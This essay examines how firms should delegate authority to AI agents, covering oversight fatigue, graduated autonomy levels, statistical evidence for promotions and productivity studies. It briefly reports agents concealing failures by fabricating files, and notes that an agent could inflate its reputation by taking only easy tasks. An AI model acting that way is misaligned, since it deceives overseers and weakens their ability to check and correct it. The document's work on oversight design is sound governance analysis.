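DeBardeleben's scheme still sends the sensitive decisions to a person. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do this job well for long under current conditions, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill to notice that something is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar pattern the irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. For example, a clerk who has spent a year approving drafts may forget which suppliers often deliver short, and one hired after the agent arrived may never have learned this.

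Training could make this worse. If developers count approvals as evidence of good work, the system learns partly from a tired clerk's quick approvals. It may then produce confident summaries that are easy to skim instead of fuller ones that raise questions. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility. Decades of automation research support their general argument, but some of their evidence on AI is preliminary, including self-reports by software developers and a study of brain activity during essay writing. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way.

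Some of their remedies would suit an accounts department:

- The clerk writes down the amount they would pay before seeing the agent's draft.
- Managers plant known errors in some drafts to see whether reviewers catch them.
- Staff regularly match invoices by hand to keep up the skill.
- The firm stops rewarding reviewers for the number of drafts they clear.

All of these use up some of the time the agent saved. Planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff.

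Their argument is a problem for the co-worker view, but it also implies a limit on what a firm can achieve by naming an owner. A clerk who gets 300 drafts a day and has no time to read them is mainly there to take the blame. Governance professionals in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describe the same difficulty. They want problems with agents to have a clear owner, but find it hard to keep human oversight of every agent and decision.

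### The case against full autonomy

A year earlier, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had argued for an outright limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers wrote, and at the third it chooses a tool and the inputs for it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, and at the fifth it writes and runs new code. The invoice agent is at the fourth level, because people still decide which tools exist. Mitchell and colleagues prefer such semi-autonomous systems to fully autonomous ones, so their thesis does not rule out most ordinary delegation.

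The researchers reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers can contain a security problem by restricting the code an agent can reach, but an agent that writes its own code may create breaches they did not foresee. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against this risk. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. Those people needed both a second source of information and the power to say no, so the episode supports DeBardeleben's separate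 checks as much as it supports human control.

The paper does not define full autonomy clearly enough to support its thesis. Its list of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, while its main text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now write and run code every day, often in restricted environments. The paper therefore opposes a common office tool on the broader definition, but only systems that few firms would knowingly install on the narrower one. It also sorts risks by kind without measuring how often harm occurs. An accounts department can still take from it the sensible rule that people should decide what tools the agent has.

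### Trust in things that nobody can punish

Firms already rely on many things that cannot be punished. An accounts department trusts its spreadsheet, and a warehouse trusts its scales, because someone has tested them, a manufacturer guarantees them, or a contract sets who pays if they fail. DeBardeleben discusses this objection using autopilots and medical devices as examples, and thinks it is partly right. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* likens delegating work to an agent to outsourcing it.

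A personal stake also matters less among people than the argument suggests. In the basic version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate earns the same wage whatever he proposes. The superior still benefits from relying on him when he is better informed and wants roughly what she wants. His private interests, such as his career, may lead him to propose the wrong project. An AI agent has no career to advance, but the 2026 paper by Mitchell and colleagues cites research in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by fabricating files.

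A firm can have good reason to rely on a delegate it cannot punish. But tests, warranties and contracts work because people and companies respond to them. A maker of scales, for example, repairs faulty ones because it would otherwise lose money or customers. A firm that uses an agent still needs a person or company with something to lose if the agent fails, and calling the agent an employee does not provide one.

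A test or warranty also needs a description of what the product should do. Scales should show the right weight within a stated margin, and a firm can set a similar standard for an agent's arithmetic. A standard for deciding whether to query £220 with a long-standing supplier is much harder to write. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most organisations can't afford to test its multi-step behaviour thoroughly.

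A warranty also pays only after the loss. DeBardeleben answers the autopilot comparison by arguing that a firm has to turn its responsibility into controls that work before the agent acts, since knowing who will pay for a mistake doesn't prevent it. OpenAI and the MIT researchers agree that people remain accountable, so the tool view differs from theirs mainly in requiring the firm to name the person before the agent starts work, and to give that person the information and time to check the agent's work and the power to stop it. A clerk who has to answer for 300 payments a day must be free to hold back the ones they can't check, even if the firm then gets less of the extra capacity it wanted.

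## The case for granting authority by degrees

Even after a firm names someone to answer for the invoice agent, it must decide whether the agent drafts payments or makes them. On one view, this decision matters more than whether staff call the agent a colleague or a tool. The firm should give the agent limited authority, widen it only on evidence that the agent can handle more, and keep the power to take it back. Michael Collins's comparison with a junior employee covers most of this, but not what should happen when the vendor replaces the model.

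### Lessons from delegation and outsourcing

Managers already delegate work on terms like these. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that delegating to an AI agent is neither wise nor reckless in itself. He thinks much of the resistance looks like a moral panic, because critics condemn delegating to agents when managers routinely delegate to subordinates and suppliers. A manager who delegates well states the outcome, gives the delegate enough authority and resources, sets constraints, checks progress and provides an escalation path. Spinellis would not delegate work if the manager can't evaluate the results or if nobody could detect and correct a failure in time.

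He takes one of his warnings from Barings, a 230-year-old bank that collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and its back office, and unclear reporting lines left nobody clearly responsible for supervising him. This let him hide his losses until they ruined the bank. The inquiry blamed management for failing to understand the trading, separate the duties and act on warnings. A firm would repeat part of this mistake if it let the invoice agent both approve bills and reconcile the payments.

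Boeing's trouble with the 787 airliner came from outsourcing completed sections of the aircraft to suppliers around the world, which lost it some of its ability to see problems and fix them at their source. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. Spinellis concludes that an organisation needs to keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge it and replace the supplier. This is another reason for clerks to keep matching some invoices by hand.

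Spinellis also thinks agents need tighter technical controls than people do. An agent can make thousands of changes before a person completes one, so it can repeat a small misunderstanding across every invoice. It doesn't normally grow into a job as an employee does, and its vendor may change its behaviour without telling anyone. He would therefore delegate bounded, observable and reversible tasks with objective checks, but not final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions. Under that rule, the invoice agent could schedule payments that staff still have time to cancel, but it could not make a same-day transfer on its own.

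### Google DeepMind's procedure

Tomašev and colleagues turn these principles into a procedure. They begin with eleven properties of the task, which the table lists as questions for the accounts department.

| Property | Question for the accounts department |
|---|---|
| Complexity | How many steps and how much reasoning does an invoice take? |
| Criticality | How serious is a wrong payment? |
| Uncertainty | How unclear are the documents, or the chances of success? |
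| Duration | Does the work take minutes or days? |
| Cost | What do we pay for the computing? |
| Resource requirements | Which tools, data and permissions does the work need? |
| Constraints | Which laws and company rules apply? |
| Verifiability | How easily can we check the result? |
| Reversibility | Can we undo a mistake? |
| Contextuality | How much sensitive background must the agent see? |
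| Subjectivity | How far is the right answer a matter of preference? |

The delegator then splits the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task again until each part fits an available check, such as an automated test. "Deal with this invoice" is too broad, so the department might split it into comparing quantities, recomputing the total, comparing bank details with those on file, and deciding whether to query a shortfall. A simple program can check the comparisons and the arithmetic. But whether to bother a long-standing supplier about £220 is a matter of judgement, however finely the department divides the work. Splitting therefore can't make every task suitable for an agent, but it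 lets delegators reserve the unsuitable parts for people.

Next, the delegator matches each part to an agent or person with the right skills, enough time and an acceptable price. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents would scale, and prefer open markets in which agents and people bid for tasks. The contract would specify how the delegator will verify the work and what happens after a breach. It would also protect the delegate, for instance with compensation if the delegator cancels. A mid-sized firm with one invoice agent only has to choose between the agent and a clerk. For high-consequence work, the cost of monitoring the agent properly may make the clerk cheaper.

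The delegator also decides how much freedom an agent has, from following a strict specification for a narrow task to choosing its own sub-goals for a broader objective. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which this freedom changes with the agent's record. An agent that has earned little trust faces mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. The connected systems have to enforce these limits.

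Before the work starts, both sides agree on how it will be monitored. The accounts department could check only the final payment, or it could follow each step. It could ask the agent for progress reports or watch for changes in the payment system. It could also read the agent's written reasoning, though that isn't always reliable. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it has to vouch for that agent's work in a signed report. The span of control, the number of agents one person can reliably watch, limits how much of this monitoring a firm can leave to people.

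Finally, the delegator reassigns work when the agent misses its targets, overspends, fails a check or stops responding, or when the task itself changes. The delegator looks for the cause and chooses a response based on whether the firm can undo the failure. If a draft approval fails a check, software can automatically pass the invoice to another agent. If a large, irreversible payment looks wrong, the software should stop the agent or call a person. Tomašev and colleagues add cooldown periods, because a task could otherwise keep passing between barely qualified agents.

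The paper proposes the procedure but reports no experiments. Much of it also concerns markets in which agents hire one another and contracts hold payment in escrow, which an accounts department doesn't need. Tomašev and colleagues accept that small, predictable tasks should be exempt from the procedure, since following it could take more effort than the task is worth.

### Authority as a separate decision

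Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, looks at delegation within a single office process. He starts from an experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less often correct on another. The researchers called the limit of AI's abilities a jagged frontier because tasks that look alike to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Success at one step is therefore weak evidence about the next. Holmström concludes that "capability is not authority". Even if an agent can draft excellent replies to customers, the firm still has to decide separately whether it may send them.

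Firms can give an agent new authority without noticing, by changing the interface. In Holmström's main example, an agent drafts replies to billing questions and staff send them. Someone then adds a button that sends a draft in one click, or lets the software update case records, and the agent's output begins to take effect with hardly any human work.

Holmström's remedy is a "delegation contract", an internal record with no legal force. It states the agent's purpose, what the agent may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and pass a case to a person, and what will trigger a review. In the billing example, the agent may send a standard message about an invoice's status once the ledger entries match, but it may not waive a fee or close a complaint from a customer in hardship. He describes three tiers of autonomy: giving advice, acting when set conditions hold,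 and completing routine cases without prior approval. Each move up requires a new decision, with evidence from that workflow.

For any agent that acts without a person's approval, Holmström's contract template has signature lines for the accountable manager, the business owner, a technical reviewer and a risk or legal reviewer. A firm with dozens of small agents might find this hard to sustain. He exempts casual uses, such as brainstorming, where a person substantially reviews the output before anything happens. He worries most about agents that perform well but have no written terms, because their usefulness encourages staff to give them more to do.

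### Four levels for the invoice agent

An agent can have different levels of authority for different tasks. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes setting a trust level for each skill. A sales agent could then assess potential customers freely but only draft its side of a contract negotiation. The table shows four levels for one of the invoice agent's skills, paying suppliers already on file. Changes to bank details go to a person at every level.

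| Level | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Prepares each approval | Approve every payment |
| Pay below a limit | Schedules payments under £500 | Approve everything else |
| Pay unless stopped | Schedules payments up to £10,000 for Friday's run | Read the list and cancel any doubtful payment before Friday |
| Pay with sampled audits | Makes payments up to £10,000 at once | Audit a random 5% afterwards |

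Suppose the agent overlooks a short delivery and approves £4,400 for 38 chairs instead of £4,180. An agent that only drafts, or that pays only below £500, has to send this invoice to a clerk, who may catch the mistake. An agent that may pay without prior approval, but can be stopped, pays on Friday unless somebody objects. Under sampled audits, the agent has already paid, and there is a 95% chance that no auditor will look at that invoice.

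Each level needs a further safeguard. A limit of £500 per payment doesn't limit the total, so a fraudster posing as a known supplier could send forty bills of £490 and collect £19,600. The firm also needs a daily limit. Where the agent pays unless someone stops it, the firm is protected only if someone reads the list of pending payments. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine reports, without giving a source, that 70% of employees are comfortable with AI acting autonomously if they can step in. But that option doesn't help a clerk who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

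Sampled audits are better at estimating an error rate than at catching individual errors. If the agent pays 10,000 invoices a year and gets 1% of them wrong, a 5% sample will find about five of the hundred errors. The auditor should therefore check all the largest payments as well as the random sample. Spinellis's rule would stop a firm from reaching this level, at least for payments it can't recover.

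*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes different rules for promoting and demoting AI agents. A promotion requires evidence of competence at the skill in question and a recorded decision by a person, whereas the system demotes an agent automatically when the quality of its work falls. This suits an accounts department, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some of a clerk's time, while a late one can cost the firm a significant sum.

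### How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose clerks have checked all 300 approvals the agent drafted, and none contained an error. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero, because an agent that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes draft 300 in a row without one.

If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

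(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. The 95% confidence means that an agent with an error rate above 3/n would have produced an error-free record this long less than 5% of the time.

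| Invoices without an error | Error rate is probably below | Errors this still allows in 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A record of 300 clean invoices supports the claim that the agent's error rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. That may be enough to let the agent pay small bills, especially if the clerks make mistakes at a similar rate. It is weak support for letting the agent make payments of up to £10,000 that nobody checks beforehand.

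The test would also usually fail an agent that gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong, half the rate the firm allows, because such an agent has about a 22% chance of completing 300 without an error. The firm can allow for this with a longer trial that permits an error. One error in 300 invoices raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and one error in about 475 brings it back to 1%. But the firm has to choose the number of invoices and permitted errors in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if managers keep testing until they see 300 clean invoices in a row.

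### Where a clean record misleads

The calculation counts only the errors that someone noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The same question applies to the clerks. If they spot only half of the agent's mistakes, 300 apparently clean invoices support the conclusion that its error rate is below 2%, not below 1%.

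A good overall record can also hide a lack of evidence about the difficult cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that drug safety researchers can apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Suppose that 15 of the 300 invoices involved a short delivery. The 3/n shortcut is slightly off for so few cases, but the full equation gives an upper limit of about 18%. If all 300 invoices came from one supplier and had the same layout, the firm would learn little about other suppliers' invoices, because the cases would be barely independent.

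Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An accounts department could inflate an agent's reputation by accident if clerks handle the difficult invoices themselves and leave the easy ones to the agent.

Rare, expensive errors are a bigger problem. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 is a skilful forgery. A record of 300 invoices then has a 94% chance of containing no forgery, in which case it can't show whether the agent would pay one. The firm could plant forgeries, but that would test the agent only against the kinds the staff thought of.

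To limit this risk, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes using evidence to judge whether an agent will mishandle its authority, and a fixed ceiling to limit what the agent could do if that evidence is wrong. The ceiling has to hold even if someone has faked the whole record. In the accounts department, a good record could raise the agent's limit from £500 to £10,000, but no further. The firm would choose £10,000 based on how much it could afford to lose, and would enforce a daily ceiling in the same way.

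### When the record expires

A model update can void the record, so Holmström wants firms to recertify an agent's authority, which means renewing, narrowing or withdrawing it. His triggers include a new model, a changed prompt, a new data source or connection, a change of policy, an incident, and a shift in how often staff override the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that authority may become inappropriate even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, criminals might start copying the invoices of the firm's largest supplier.

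Frequent model updates make it hard to build a long record. A department that processes 100 invoices a week needs 30 weeks to collect 3,000 clean ones. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the agent will never reach that number on live work alone.

The firm can shorten the wait by running the updated agent on, say, 3,000 archived invoices before the agent makes another payment. *Soei* (2026) proposes something similar for coding agents, which would lose a level automatically if repeated tests or live results crossed a threshold after a model upgrade. Testing on old invoices would reveal many new mistakes, but the archive won't contain next year's frauds, and its "right" answers include any errors the clerks made. The firm should also repeat the test regularly, because the vendor may not announce every change.

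Some small changes don't justify a full reset. Rewording the note that goes with a query gives the firm little reason to doubt the agent's arithmetic, and a firm that sent the agent back to drafting after every such edit would never get much use out of it. Holmström lists prompt changes among his triggers without saying how large they must be, so the workflow's owner has to judge how much testing each one needs.

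### How far the proposals have been tested

The 3/n bound is established mathematics, but most of the rest is only proposed. Holmström's contract is conceptual, and he reports no trial of it in a firm. *The Agentic Company OS* gives no general rule for how results should move a skill between levels. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) finds that none of the earlier work it reviews specifies a rule for moving a working agent between levels or examines how such a rule behaves. It studies one such rule, including how the rule restricts an agent and restores its authority, and whether the rule is stable.

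Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, tested a way of measuring how much independence an agent has in practice. They separate an agent's authority from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes the decisions it is allowed to make. Their score combines two rates. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share on which it consulted someone else. The autonomy score (AS) is

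AS = w₁IR + w₂(1 − CR)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the invoice agent carried out 1,000 tasks in a month, created 400 of them itself and consulted a clerk on 250, equal weights would give a score of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.58. A rise to 0.8 when nobody had widened the agent's authority would be a good reason to investigate.

The researchers tried the score in 240 simulated runs of the beer distribution game, in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep costs down while orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Language-model agents ran all four companies. The researchers gave one company at a time instructions that ranged from leaving every decision to the user to full independence, and kept the other three in the middle of that range. Higher autonomy went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer.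 It had no statistically significant link with costs for the factory or the wholesaler.

Trumpler and colleagues reasonably conclude that firms should not expect more autonomy to improve performance automatically. They also suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight, but their experiment can't support this. The simulated user approved every request, so the retailer's worse results were not caused by a lack of human judgement. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions gave them only limited control over autonomy and that the scores clustered at the high end.

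The autonomy score can also be misleading when a user approves everything, because it measures how often an agent consults someone but not what that person does with the request. An invoice agent that asked a clerk about every payment would have a low autonomy score even if the clerk approved them all without looking.

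## Do agents make shelved projects feasible?

Reading lists of pending payments, auditing samples and retesting an agent after each update all take staff time, which shelved projects already lacked. OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless argue that agents add enough capacity to make such projects feasible. That could be true of some projects in a firm and not others, because people still have to do part of the work.

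### When a shelved project becomes worth doing

A project is worth doing when its value exceeds the combined cost of producing the work, specifying and checking it, and the losses the firm can expect from errors. If an agent produces the work, the condition is

V > C + hw + pL

where V is the project's value to the firm, C is the cost of computing, h is the number of hours staff spend specifying and checking the work, w is the cost of an hour of their time, p is the probability of a serious error and L is the loss it would cause.

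Suppose a wholesaler wants to merge its duplicate customer records, which would save it $20,000 in returned deliveries and misdirected bills. Staff would need 300 hours to do this by hand, at $100 an hour, so the firm shelves the project. An agent could compare the records for $2,000 in computing. Staff would still spend 60 hours explaining what counts as the same customer and checking the proposed merges. There would also be a 5% chance that they miss a bad batch of merges, which would cost the firm $50,000.

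| | By hand | With an agent | With an agent, messier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Staff time | $30,000 (300 hours) | $6,000 (60 hours) | $16,000 (160 hours) |
| Expected loss from errors | Not counted | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total cost | $30,000 | $10,500 | $20,500 |
| Decision on a $20,000 project | Shelve | Go ahead | Shelve |

The agent costs the same in the last two columns, but with messier records, staff have to open most of the proposed merges to bring the risk down to 5%. That extra work alone is enough to shelve the project again, since it breaks even at 155 hours of staff time. A firm deciding whether an agent makes a project feasible should therefore start by estimating how long people will spend on it, because the agent's price may be a poor guide.

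Cutting the checks doesn't necessarily help. Skipping 40 hours of checking saves $4,000, but if that raises the risk of a $50,000 loss by eight percentage points, it also adds $4,000 in expected losses. A small firm that couldn't survive such a loss should give the risk more weight than its expected cost.

The calculation also implies a limit on the value of most revived projects. If the wholesaler shelved this one only because of its cost, it must be worth less than the $30,000 it would have cost by hand. After costs, the gain from reviving it is only $9,500. A project can be worth much more if the firm shelved it for another reason, such as nobody having the right skills or the only specialist being busy all year. Friar partly means this kind of project when she writes about processes that demanded too much specialist time.

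### Work that staff would not otherwise have done

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, survey respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model, was work they would not otherwise have done. They also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so the extra work was very roughly 16% of their total.

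Most of their examples are modest. People built nice-to-have dashboards, wrote documentation and tests, or explored research ideas that would not have been worth exploring by hand. Anthropic also analysed records from Claude Code, its coding agent, and classified 8.6% of the tasks as fixes for minor annoyances that engineers would usually put off, such as badly organised code. This figure can't confirm the 27%, because small fixes are only one kind of extra work and the two percentages measure different things. But it shows that some of the revived work is very small.

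The interviews suggest that people returned to these jobs first because the results are easy to check. A dashboard can take days to build, but the person who wanted it can quickly see whether it works. Engineers preferred to delegate tasks that take much less effort to check than to do. One described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacked the engineer's knowledge of the team's code and explaining it could take longer than doing the job. More than half of the survey's respondents said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. Some people spent much more time on tasks with Claude than without it, mainly because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

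Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the survey. The answers were not anonymous, so staff may have rated their employer's product too favourably. About half of the respondents volunteered after seeing a post in the company's chat channels, and of those whom the researchers approached directly, only 31% replied, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Nobody checked whether the extra work was useful. The models have also improved considerably since August 2025, so the share may be quite different now.

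*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) draws on a newer survey, from August 2026, that asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. The question was optional, so developers with a good example had more reason to answer. Microsoft also sells AI, so it has an interest in positive answers.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) uses a better method, an anonymous staff survey at a single company. Staff said whether each AI tool had enabled work in the past month that they would not otherwise have done. Those who used a coding agent for more kinds of tasks reported this extra work more often, and named more colleagues whom it would otherwise have needed. This fits the idea that agents spare people from finding a specialist, but it could also mean that keen users give more favourable answers to every question.

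*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people across many industries by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the survey, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public and social sector. Agents have evidently made some projects cheap enough to change a budget decision. However, many of these organisations would otherwise have bought the software, so they saved the purchase price rather than gaining something they had been doing without. McKinsey advises companies on AI, but it has less reason than a software vendor to exaggerate the 32% figure.

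### What an agent-workday measures

The figure Friar cites, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure measures effort. A researcher who keeps four agents running through a working day adds four agent-workdays, even if none of them produces anything useful. The figure has risen quickly. Before June 2026, total agent running time was still below total human working time. But OpenAI warns that measures like the amount of code are easier to gather than to interpret. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

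People also remain involved in much of the work. Over the six months OpenAI studied, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning.

OpenAI has more relevant evidence of added capacity, though it is anecdotal. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance has fallen because researchers now ask agents, and one team has stopped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. This is close to what we would expect from the co-worker argument, because specialists have gained time for work they had put off. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but by then its researchers also had much more computing power.

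According to the same publication, the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. If the wholesaler's staff used agents at the median rate for their 60 hours, or seven and a half working days, the computing would cost $4,500 instead of $2,000. The project would still go ahead at a total of $13,000. At $7,000 a day, the computing alone would cost $52,500, more than paying people to do the whole job by hand.

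Most firms spend far less than that, but about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had already restricted its use of AI because of operating costs. Michael Chui, a co-author, explains that the price per unit of text has fallen, but the amount of text that models process has grown faster.

### More code at one company

Software development offers the best evidence on whether extra effort becomes finished work, because developers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells customer support software. Its products include AI features, but it buys its coding tools from other companies. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before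 it is merged into the main code.

The company reached its target, with pull requests per active developer rising 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they began using the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, which is smaller than the total rise because some of that rise affected everyone. The size of the effect is uncertain, since two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18% after developers adopted AI, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience.

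The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. At the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests for new features were 2.1 times as common and bug fixes 2.6 times as common, against 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The new features may well include work that the company would have left undone. The bug fixes are harder to interpret, because the records do not show whether developers were repairing old faults, which would count as reviving shelved projects, or fixing their agents' mistakes, which would not.

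Managers had the largest increase, about 86%, perhaps because agents let people who had little time for programming contribute again. But the gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A firm with many overdue repairs to a twenty-year-old system may therefore get less from agents than one that wants to build something new.

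Computing was a small part of the cost at this company. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. Each extra pull request therefore cost roughly $45 in extra computing, the price of less than half an hour of staff time at the wholesaler's rate. The $45 excludes spending on another coding tool and all staff time. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company increasingly handed review to automated tools. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company encouraged experiments and set no limit on spending. They add that none of their checks measures what the extra code was worth.

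### How much of the extra code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version the developer publishes for others to use.

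| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair to agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot publish software directly. Excluding these agents, commits still rose by 140%, so most of the gap remains.

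The researchers explain the gap by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. A simplified version of their model shows the consequence. Suppose finished output Y depends equally on code A and human effort H:

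Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If A and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises finished output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by about 26%, and even an unlimited supply would add little more, because the same people still have to turn the code into something others can use. If the firm doubled human effort as well as code, output would double. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the model supports the main lesson of the wholesaler's calculation, that agents help least where people's work holds up the project.

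Demirer and colleagues then used data from four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to check whether anyone used the new software. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. A growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps might be poor, or users might need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

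An app with only twelve users in one warehouse could easily repay its cost, although it would look worthless in an app store. The study covers mostly public code and leaves out software that companies build for their own use, such as the forecasting tool that OpenAI's finance employee made. Many shelved projects are of this kind, so the results are better evidence against a boom in successful new products than against the usefulness of small internal tools.

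### Why the profit figures are hard to read

If agents revived many valuable projects, some of the value should eventually appear in profits. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents at large organisations who said they were using agents beyond a trial rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at about 37%, while 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

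The flat profit figure is weaker evidence against agents than it looks. Scaling rose only at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which employed a little over a third of the respondents, and stayed at 22% at smaller ones. Even if every organisation that newly scaled agents had earned its first profit from AI as a result, the overall share would have risen by only about five percentage points. Many of them may already have been earning something from chatbots or other AI, which would make the rise smaller. The figure also counts how many organisations report an effect, not how large it is, so profits from AI could have doubled at some companies without changing it.

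Still, the survey gives little evidence that agents have already opened up large new sources of income. The share of respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant also stayed at about 6%. Most organisations did not turn the extra capacity into savings on staff either, as only 14% of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year. Tinkoff and colleagues did not ask where the time went. People may have spent it on extra work of low value, better work, checking what AI produced, or projects that haven't yet produced a return.

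Nearly three-quarters of the successful 6% said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful group was also more likely to build software instead of buying it. The redesign finding fits the weak-link explanation, since a redesign can remove a bottleneck that more agents would make worse. As in Weill and Woerner's survey, though, this is only a correlation between redesign and success.

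### Why hours saved overstate the gain

Companies often report how many hours agents save. In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a note on why such estimates run high. Its author analysed 5,305 records of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the author compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The author regards these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is much smaller.

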